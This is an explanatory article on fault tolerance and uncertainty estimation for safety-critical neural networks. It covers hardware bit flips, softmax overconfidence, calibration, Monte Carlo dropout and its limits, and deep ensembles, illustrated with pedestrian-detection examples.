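# Uncertainty estimation and fault tolerance in safety-critical deep learning systems

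## What is a fault in a deep learning system, and what does tolerating it mean?

Uncertainty estimation and fault tolerance are methods for keeping a system safe when one of its parts produces a wrong result. Fault tolerance comes from computer engineering and means continuing to deliver a safe service despite faults. Uncertainty estimation comes from statistics and machine learning, and attaches to a model's output a number that indicates how far to trust it. Both are used in safety-critical deep learning, where an error by a deep neural network could injure someone, for instance in a car or a clinic. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

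Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera. For every frame, a network outputs boxes around objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Planning software brakes if a pedestrian's box lies in the car's path. A woman steps off the kerb, and no box appears. Radiation may have flipped a bit in the memory that holds the weights. Labellers may have skipped pedestrians half hidden by parked cars in the training images, so the network learned to ignore them. Or the hardware and software could be exactly as designed, but the woman is carrying a large sheet of reflective board in low sun, and no training image resembled that. The car drives on in each case, but a measure that would have prevented one of these accidents may not prevent the others.

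### From fault to failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Faults can be dormant. For example, a flipped bit in a stored weight does no harm until the network uses that weight.

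The chain repeats at every level of a system, because a component's failure acts as a fault in whatever contains it. The flipped bit (a fault) produces wrong intermediate values (errors), which cause the detector to omit the pedestrian from its list (a failure of the detector). The car as a whole has not yet failed. The incomplete list is an error inside the car, and a radar that reports an obstacle could still stop it from becoming a failure. Most of this subject concerns the interval between an error inside the system and a failure of the whole system.

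Many errors disappear on their own. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, or the system may have more capacity than it needs, which Avižienis and colleagues call unintentional redundancy. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training language models on unreliable hardware, lists three outcomes for a hardware fault that reaches the software: no effect, silent data corruption, or a visible failure such as a crash. For a pedestrian detector, silent corruption is more dangerous than a crash because the wrong result looks like a right one.

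The outcome depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers store a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction (or mantissa) that sets its precise value. For a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains that such flips arise when a high-energy particle strikes the circuit and frees electric charge, and that smaller transistors need less charge to change state. *RangeGuard* (2026) flipped bits at random at a rate of one in a hundred million. Most runs stayed reasonably accurate, but some collapsed towards zero accuracy, which an average over the runs would hide.

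In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in three widely used object detection networks and compared the detections on each image with those of the undamaged network. A flip in a weight silently changed the detections in 1.5% to 4.2% of cases. In the YOLOv3 detector, tested on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, a weight flip that changed the detections added an average of 59 false objects to an image and removed about 22% of the correct ones.

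### Three kinds of fault

The flipped bit is a random hardware fault. Engineers can't predict when such a fault will occur, but they can estimate how often and plan for that rate. Such faults may be transient or permanent. A flip in an intermediate result is gone by the next frame, while a flip in a stored weight stays until the weight is reloaded. A memory cell stuck at 1 stays that way until someone replaces the part.

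The labelling mistake is a systematic fault. People introduced it during development, every car that runs the software has it, and its effects recur whenever the same conditions do. A line of code that swaps the red and blue channels of the image is also a systematic fault. A failure rate per hour of operation is of little use for such faults, because failures depend on how often the triggering conditions arise. The remedy is to find and correct the defect.

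The case of the woman with the reflective board shows a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of a correctly built system that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) attributes such limits in road vehicles to either inadequate specification or inadequate performance, and notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning. Unusual scenes are a regular source of these limits. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, mentions a cycling event or a carnival as situations that may differ strongly from a car's training data, and points out that no realistic dataset can cover every situation.

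The last two kinds are hard to separate. Any gap in the training data could be called a development mistake, and ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency can be considered a systematic fault. ISO still distinguishes them because the remedies differ. If the labelling instructions said to mark half-hidden pedestrians and the annotators did not, an audit against the instructions will find the defect. If nobody thought of reflective boards, there is no instruction to audit against, and developers have to search for scenes they did not foresee.

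### What tolerance involves

Fault tolerance begins once prevention has failed. Something must first detect the error, and the system must then keep it from spreading to healthy components. In the car, this could mean withholding a suspect frame from the planning software. The system must then return to a usable state, and Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. In rollback, the system returns to an earlier good state, for example by reloading the weights from a protected copy and processing the frame again. In rollforward, it moves to a new state free of the error, such as driving slowly on radar alone. In compensation, it has enough redundant information to correct the error directly.

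Three processors that run the same network and vote are an example of compensation. If one returns a wrong list and the other two agree, the system uses their answer and the error does not reach the output. Engineers call this masking. A system that masks every error can lose one processor after another while its output still looks correct, so practical designs usually detect and report errors as well as masking them.

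This kind of redundancy assumes that the copies fail independently. Hardware tends to break in one place at a time, so identical copies work well against random hardware faults. They don't help with the labelling mistake, because all three processors run the same weights and will all wrongly classify the road as clear. Avižienis and colleagues recommend separate designs for such faults. This is less effective for neural networks, since two different networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data. Another type of sensor gives more independence, though two sensors can also fail together. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If a single event shifts both readings in the same direction, which is a common-cause failure, the difference stays small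 and the comparison misses the error.

The benefit of fault-tolerance mechanisms depends on their coverage, the probability that they work given that an error has occurred. If a detector detects nine errors in ten, one in ten goes untreated even when the response to detected errors is perfect.

How a system responds to a detected error depends on whether stopping is safe. A fail-safe system's failures have, to an acceptable extent, only minor consequences, and such a system is usually designed to move to a safe state as soon as it detects an error. An X-ray reader that withholds its result and refers the image to a radiologist is fail-safe, provided that the radiologist has time to look. A fail-operational system has to keep delivering its essential service after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. An aircraft in flight cannot switch off its controls, and a driverless car in the middle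 lane of a motorway cannot switch off its perception, because it needs enough working equipment to reach the hard shoulder. Fail-operational design therefore costs more, because it requires a second means of doing the job as well as error detection.

### Where an uncertainty estimate fits

In this scheme, an uncertainty estimate serves mainly to detect errors and does not correct them. A component called an uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. The system then needs a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to a person. Even a perfect estimate doesn't help if there is no fallback, or if the fallback takes longer than the car has before impact.

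The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss an error, and each kind of fault in the pedestrian example can make it miss one. Wrong labels train a network to give wrong answers with high confidence. A missed pedestrian has no box, so the monitor has no score to compare with a threshold unless it also reads the weak candidates that the detector discarded. A hardware fault can corrupt the score along with everything else. In experiments by Qutub and colleagues, when a weight flip silently changed YOLOv3's detections, average confidence rose from between 0.52 and 0.65 to about 1.00. In Faster R-CNN, another detector, such flips removed between a tenth and a third of the correct detections on average and left confidence almost unchanged. These results concern ordinary confidence scores, but a dedicated uncertainty estimate computed from the same damaged weights is exposed to the same fault.

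The cause of the uncertainty also matters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a distant figure at dusk covers six pixels and careful people disagree about whether it is a child or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For example, if the training set contained no electric scooters, the network has no sound basis for classifying one. More training images would fix the scooter problem but not the dusk problem. The distinction depends on the equipment, since a sharper camera might resolve the figure at dusk. It is still useful in practice because an unfamiliar input should raise epistemic uncertainty, whereas a method that captures only the ambiguity in the training data may give no warning.

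### Why a confidence score can mislead

The score that a classifier already produces could serve as an uncertainty estimate with no extra computation. A classifier computes one raw number per class, and a function called softmax converts these into positive numbers that sum to one. For raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the softmax score of class k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and post become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax scores look like probabilities and can behave like them on inputs similar to the training data.

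Two features of the formula cause trouble on unfamiliar inputs. The scores must sum to one over the listed classes, so the formula can't give any score to "none of these". The scores also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Multiplying the three numbers above by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the pedestrian's score to 0.993. Any input that makes these differences large therefore produces high confidence, whether or not it resembles a pedestrian.

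Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks must make such predictions. ReLU units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function inside each. If almost any input is scaled up by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. Within that region, every raw score is a straight-line function of α. The class whose score has the largest slope therefore leads the others by a margin that grows without limit, and its softmax score tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same slopes within a region.

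Camera images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to them. Their measurements show a milder form of the problem. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes. Average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test images and 0.80 on the house numbers. The confidence score therefore carried some information, but it was poor at detecting unfamiliar images, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class to the network removes the unlimited growth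 in confidence.

### Calibration

Calibration is a separate property of the scores. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with zero being perfect.

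In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested several generations of image classifiers and found the newer ones underconfident on familiar data, whereas earlier research had found neural networks generally overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, classified 86.2% of images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides all raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016.

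How well the correction works depends on how closely the held-out data match conditions on the road. At the two most severe levels of image corruption that Hekler and colleagues tested, temperature scaling left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was without correction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that a constant fitted on clear images did not reduce the calibration error on heavily clouded ones, which was 0.400 before correction and 0.403 after.

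To detect errors, a monitor needs an uncertainty score that is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Perfect calibration does not guarantee this. A classifier that is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence on every image is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on its confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, a well-known attempt to obtain such a signal, reuses a training technique called dropout. Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network with many weights fits the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new data. At each training step, the program chooses units at random, each with a probability p that is often between 0.1 and 0.5, and sets their outputs to zero. The usual implementation also multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), so that the next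 layer receives the same amount on average. With p at 0.5, a unit that would have output 3 contributes 0 half the time and 6 the other half. Since any unit may be missing, the network cannot learn to rely on one particular combination of units. Because n units allow 2ⁿ patterns of presence and absence, training can also be seen as adjusting a very large family of thinned networks that share one set of weights. Developers ordinarily turn dropout off after training, so the same input always gives the same output. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the network several times on one input, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

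## How does dropout give an uncertainty estimate, and how reliable is it?

Monte Carlo dropout is popular mainly because it is easy to add to an existing network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that it works with any network already trained with dropout, without changing the weights. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples, which here are the repeated runs of the network. Critics accept the procedure but dispute what the spread of the outputs measures.

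### The procedure

After a network is trained with dropout, the program runs T forward passes on each input, switching off a new random set of units each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

In regression, where the network estimates a quantity such as a distance, the usual measure of spread is the variance. If the passes give outputs ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on, with mean ȳ, then

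variance ≈ (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)² + 1/τ

The first term is the sample variance of the passes and represents epistemic uncertainty. The second is the variance of the noise in the data and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Its inverse, τ, is the model's precision. Suppose four passes estimate a pedestrian's distance as 18, 20, 21 and 21 metres. The mean is 20 and the sample variance is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. If the noise variance is 0.5, the total variance is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 metres. The basic method uses one value of τ for all inputs, so a foggy image gets the same noise term as a clear one.

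Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 10 passes is typically off by about 25%, and one from 100 passes by about 7%. The passes can run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass, although *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that limited hardware may not allow this.

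### Entropy and mutual information

In classification, each pass gives a softmax score for every class, and the program averages these scores over the passes. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the averages, called predictive entropy:

H = −Σ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

where p̄ₖ is the average score of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which makes that maximum 1.

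Predictive entropy can be equally high when every pass gives the classes similar probabilities and when different passes confidently predict different classes. Mutual information distinguishes these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes from the entropy of their averaged prediction, which leaves only the disagreement between passes. The table shows both measures for a classifier choosing between "pedestrian" and "post".

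| Score for "pedestrian" on four passes | Mean | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.495 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0 |

When every pass gives 0.5, each pass has an entropy of 0.693, the same as the entropy of the average, so the difference is zero. Every thinned network gives the image an ambiguous score, as with the six-pixel figure at dusk, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. When half the passes give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the entropy of the average is still 0.693, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.199. The difference is about 0.495 when calculated before rounding. Each thinned network gives a score close to 0 or 1, but half of them favour the opposite class from the other half. This suggests that the training data did not determine how to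 classify such an image, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a split into epistemic and aleatoric parts to choose the most informative points for further training.

If the object is really a post, all the passes in the last row are wrong, but both measures stay low. The method can detect an error only when the thinned networks disagree.

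Gal and Ghahramani used a small digit classifier to show how disagreement between dropout passes can reveal uncertainty. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the raw scores of the competing classes overlapped from pass to pass. The softmax score could vary over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so on a single pass the network could have classified the image as a 5 with high confidence.

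### The Bayesian argument

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian inference instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data, and updates this to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training data. The prediction is the average of the outputs from all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. If settings that are plausible given the data produce different outputs for an input, the prediction is uncertain.

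Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, q, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that reproduces dropout. For each layer, it generates a weight matrix

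W = M · diag(z)

where M is a matrix of adjustable numbers and z is a random list of ones and zeros, one for each unit that feeds the layer. A zero removes everything that this unit contributes. Drawing a random network from q is therefore the same as applying dropout to a network with weights M. The quantity to minimise is

−Σₙ E[ln p(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E is the average over networks drawn from q. The first term is large when the networks fit the training examples badly, and the second when q strays far from the prior.

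Computing the first term exactly would require averaging over every dropout pattern. Gal and Ghahramani instead estimate it by drawing one random pattern per example, as dropout training already does. This estimate is correct on average. After some approximation, the second term becomes a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, a penalty called weight decay that developers routinely add to keep weights small. Ordinary dropout training with weight decay therefore minimises the Bayesian objective and gives the developer an approximate posterior without further training. Other variational methods typically store a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the number of values to learn.

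The argument depends on several assumptions. The posterior that q approximates belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions that statisticians use to model uncertainty directly. The derivation places dropout before every layer of weights, whereas the digit classifier had it only before the last. The approximation of the second term requires a large number of hidden units. Finally, the precision, the weight decay λ and the number of training examples N must satisfy

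τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

where p is the probability of keeping a unit and l is the prior length-scale, which expresses how quickly the user expects the function to vary. A developer who picks λ for accuracy alone has therefore also fixed a relation between the noise level and the length-scale, probably without noticing.

The original experiments gave the argument some support. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to predict values well beyond the last date. Ordinary dropout gave a nonsensical prediction with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout with ReLU units was just as wrong, but the spread of its predictions increased with distance from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded.

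Gal and Ghahramani also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. They scored each method by log-likelihood, which penalises both inaccurate predictions and misplaced confidence, and dropout had the best average on all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for the better of the two rivals. However, the same network with a dropout rate of zero, which makes all its passes identical, scored −2.59. So most of the score on this dataset came from the prediction and the noise term, which they tuned on held-out data, and only a little came from dropout.

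### Is the approximation really Bayesian?

Dropout can produce only a finite number of weight settings, one for each pattern of switched-off units. The true posterior is spread over a continuum and gives any finite set of settings a probability of zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite whatever the weights are, so strictly speaking it can't be minimised. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani identify this problem in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Gal and Ghahramani, who made the original argument, had already noticed it and avoided it by giving each setting a tiny width, too small for a computer to represent. This adds a large constant to the objective but doesn't change which weights training selects.

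In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) generated data from a known model with ten weights and fitted the same kind of model with dropout, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible weight settings. None of these matched the true model, so the dropout distribution gave it a probability of zero, while simple bell-curve approximations gave it a positive density. Each setting is the same fitted set of weights with some replaced by zeros, so the positions of the settings reflect the design of dropout more than the uncertainty left by the data. They call the method essentially non-Bayesian and suggest viewing it as a cruder fit to a different model, whose prior makes it likely that many weights are zero.

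These objections are sound, but they matter more for the theory than for an uncertainty monitor. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble of separately trained networks, gives the exact truth a probability of zero. A monitor needs predictions that spread more where the network is wrong, and a method can provide that without approximating a posterior. The objections do remove the theoretical reason to expect such a spread, so experiments have to show whether dropout produces it.

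### More data and learned dropout rates

A Bayesian posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. For example, a coin's bias is much less uncertain after 10,000 tosses than after 10. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the dropout distribution does not narrow when the same data is repeated. Training minimises an average over the examples, which does not change when the whole dataset is copied. The best weights therefore stay the same, and so does the spread, because the dropout rate is fixed. Osband and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat contrived, but they also trained a small network on increasing amounts of data, and its dropout spread still did not converge.

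Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, give a formula for the simplest possible case. A network with K units estimates a single number by adding up one weight per unit. If r is the dropout rate and ȳ is the average of the training values, the variance after training is

K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

This formula doesn't include the number of examples or the noise in them. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 units and 3,200 examples that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. In ordinary statistics, the variance of an estimated average is the noise variance divided by the number of examples. By that measure, the uncertainty rose a hundredfold, from 0.0003 to 0.031, while the measured dropout variance rose by only about 30%.

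Gal and Ghahramani's formula for τ requires less weight decay as the dataset grows. This doesn't help here, because less weight decay allows larger weights and so a slightly larger spread.

The size of the spread therefore does not measure how much a network has learned. A monitor may still use the spread, because the developer can choose a threshold for each trained network on held-out data.

*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the problem partly to the fixed dropout rate. The best-known remedy is to learn the rate during training, which *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) does by restoring a part of the KL term that developers can ignore when the rate is fixed. This part pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the choice between keeping and dropping a unit is most random. Fitting the data pushes the rate lower, because random dropping worsens the fit. The learned rate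 falls as the number of examples grows, because the fit then carries more weight.

One obstacle is that training adjusts each value by following a slope, and a choice between exactly 0 and exactly 1 has no slope. Gal and colleagues replace it with a number that is nearly always close to 0 or 1:

z = sigmoid((ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. If r is 0.2, u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001 and keeps the unit, while u = 0.9 gives a z of about 0.9997 and in effect drops it. Because z changes smoothly with r, training can adjust r along with the weights.

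Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. With 10 points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, predictions varied less between passes, and the estimated noise was close to the true value. In a network that labels each pixel of road scenes, learned rates improved calibration and raised a standard accuracy score from 67.2 to 67.4. Results on nine small regression datasets were mixed. Among four methods ranked by log-likelihood, with 1 the best, fixed dropout had an average rank of 2.56 and learned dropout 3.56. Learned dropout improved to 2.44 only after an extra step that re-estimated the noise.

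*Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) describes learned dropout rates as converging to the same values whatever the starting rate. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that this gives no guarantee about the remaining error. A learned rate is also still one number per layer for all inputs, so it can make a network less uncertain overall as data accumulate but cannot raise the uncertainty specifically where data are missing.

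### Rate, placement and training length

Most developers still choose the dropout rate by hand, and the choice strongly affects the uncertainty estimate. In Verdoja and Kyrki's example, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 on the same data quadruples the variance, from 0.050 to 0.199. Developers often select the rate that gives the best accuracy, which may not give the best uncertainty estimate. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tested a grid of settings, found that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and used 12.5%.

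The structure of the last layer can matter even more. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger network on noisy data whose average was always 0.5. When the last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout does not affect, training set the other weights to zero, so the output came entirely from the bias. The spread disappeared, although the data were still noisy. Without the bias term, the spread was constant, at a level that depended on the dropout rate.

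Their formula also makes the variance proportional to the square of the network's estimate. A network that followed it would give twice the standard deviation for a pedestrian at 40 metres as at 20 metres, even if it was equally accurate at both distances. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same scaling in networks with several layers and noise-free data. The scaling is most visible when dropout comes just before the last layer, so they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely. Findings differ on which inner layers are best. Gal and colleagues cite an earlier search on a road-scene network in which dropout worked best in the middle layers, but their own learned dropout rates were close to zero in the first and middle layers and higher in the second and last.

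The same network and data can also give a different uncertainty estimate depending on how long the network is trained. On the carbon dioxide data, Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks with a dropout rate of 0.1 at first had a smaller spread than those with a rate of 0.2, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. Verdoja and Kyrki, however, found that the rate still mattered after training had converged, so developers can't safely assume that longer training will make the choice of rate unimportant.

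### Tuning for better uncertainty

If the default settings are poor, developers can search for better ones. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) proposes adjusting the dropout rate on held-out data after training, for a variant of dropout that multiplies each unit's output by random noise. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used three general-purpose search algorithms to choose the dropout rates and the sizes of two layers, and they added predictive entropy to the training loss.

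The largest gains in accuracy were on a set of 7,135 heart scans. With features from ResNet50, a widely used image network, one of the searches raised accuracy from 97.1% to 98.6% and cut the expected calibration error from 0.020 to 0.008. With another image network on photographs of cats and dogs, the same search reduced the calibration error only from 0.031 to 0.028, and accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. On measurements of cells from breast lumps, another search cut the error from 0.020 to 0.005. Adding entropy to the loss without any search raised the calibration error to 0.028 on the heart scans with ResNet50 features. This is not very surprising, because the published formula penalises entropy on every example, including those the network gets wrong.

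Asgharnezhad and colleagues also report "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or incorrect and uncertain. For the ResNet50 heart scans, it rose from 94.3% to between 98.2% and 98.5%, depending on the search. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score the classifier's accuracy, which was 97.1% before tuning and between 98.3% and 98.6% after it. By this measure, using the untuned monitor was worse than using none, and tuning only brought it about level. But the measure counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed error, and in a clinic a missed error usually does more harm.

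The three searches reached these similar scores with second-layer dropout rates of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.12. The layer sizes also differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives little reason to think that a task has one correct rate. The tests used data from the same collections as the training data, so they don't show how the tuned networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Gaps in the training data

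Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested that directly in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025). They generated data from known curves, each the sum of a sine wave and a random parabola, for inputs between −1.3 and 1.3. They left out every training point between −0.5 and 0.5, so a good method should be less certain there. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

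They compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, and Monte Carlo dropout. They sampled the Bayesian network's weights from the posterior, which is slow but more faithful than dropout. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network produced 95% intervals that were narrow near the training points and wider in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval had roughly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than among the training points. More noise widened it by a similar amount across the whole range.

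Djupskås and colleagues got the same result in a two-dimensional test. They trained on points outside a circle, so the training data did not show the ripples in the true surface inside it. The Gaussian process had higher variance inside the circle. The dropout network's variance was the same inside and outside, although its errors inside were large. If a pedestrian detector behaved this way, its uncertainty estimate would look normal on a scene unlike anything in its training data.

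Djupskås and colleagues tested small networks on artificial problems. They tuned the settings once, kept them fixed, and did not test learned dropout rates. The smooth curves also suited the Gaussian process, which assumes smoothness. They say that rejecting the method would take further experiments. Their results differ from the carbon dioxide test, which used a much larger network, with five layers of 1,024 units, and in which the spread did grow beyond the data. The outputs of ReLU units can also grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data, and the dropout spread grows with them. No comparable growth occurs in a gap between training points, so a wide spread far outside the data is not evidence that the method will detect a gap inside it.

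The intervals are probably flat because all the passes share one set of trained weights. The dropout patterns are independent, but at a rate of 0.15, about 72% of the units are active in both of any two passes, with the same weights. If training happened to fit a particular curve through the gap, every pass will roughly follow that curve. Running more passes measures the spread more precisely but does not add other curves that the data would have allowed.

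Djupskås and colleagues found support for this explanation when they repeated the training from different random starting weights. Four such networks had mean squared errors ranging from 0.14 to 0.33, and each had the same flat dropout interval. The networks differed from one another most where data were scarce. Pooling the predictions of several networks gave a combined interval that widened in the gap and beyond the data, much like the intervals of the two Bayesian methods. The resemblance was even closer for networks trained without dropout. The widening in the gap thus came mainly from training several networks, which takes several times as much computation as training one.

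## What do ensembles, single-pass methods and conformal prediction offer instead?

Training several networks as an ensemble is the best-established way to get disagreement where data are missing, but it takes so much computation that researchers have looked for methods that need less. Evidential and distance-aware methods try to get similar information from one network in a single pass. Conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers leave the network unchanged and use held-out data to estimate how often it is wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still treats deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods.

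### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks that have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. At run time, the system gives the input to all of them, averages their predictions and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In classification, it calculates predictive entropy and mutual information as in Monte Carlo dropout, but uses one prediction from each network instead of one from each pass.

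In regression, each network usually has two outputs, an estimate μ and a noise variance σ². For every training example with correct value y, training tries to reduce

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the first term. The network therefore learns, without noise labels, to output a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. Unlike the fixed noise term of basic Monte Carlo dropout, σ² can vary from image to image. Suppose three networks estimate a pedestrian's distance as 19, 20 and 21 metres, with noise variances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The aleatoric part is the average noise variance, 0.5. The epistemic part is the variance of the estimates, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and the total is 1.17.

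Separately trained networks disagree because a large network can fit the training data about equally well with many different sets of weights, and the random start influences which set training reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and found that the final weights of any two networks were almost at right angles to each other, as unrelated lists of numbers would be. The networks' predictions also differed, whereas snapshots of a single network late in its training made very similar predictions.

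Fort and colleagues then generated variants of one trained network in four ways, including dropout. For each variant, they measured accuracy and the share of images on which it disagreed with the original network. They divided this share by the variant's error rate, because less accurate networks disagree more often by chance. Separately trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than any of the four kinds of variant, and the gap was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

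Disagreement between ensemble members is more useful than disagreement between dropout passes. A higher dropout rate makes a network's outputs vary more, but it also reduces accuracy. Ensemble members are all good solutions, so where they disagree, the training data probably don't determine the answer.

Nothing in ordinary training forces the members to differ on an unfamiliar input, however. A simple identity shows what happens when they share an error. If μ̄ is the average of the members' estimates, then

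(μ̄ − y)² = average of (μₘ − y)² − average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

Suppose the pedestrian in the example is really 22 metres away. The three networks' squared errors are 9, 4 and 1, which average 4.67. Subtracting the spread of 0.67 leaves 4, the squared error of the ensemble's estimate of 20 metres. Disagreement therefore makes the ensemble's estimate better than a typical member's, and Gillis and Trappenberg give a similar result for classifiers. But a monitor can measure only the spread, not the ensemble's two-metre error. That error arises because the networks are wrong in the same direction, which will often happen when they have learned from the same mislabelled images.

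*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes repulsive ensembles, which add a term to the training loss that pushes members towards different predictions. The term compares predictions rather than weights because two different sets of weights can compute nearly the same function.

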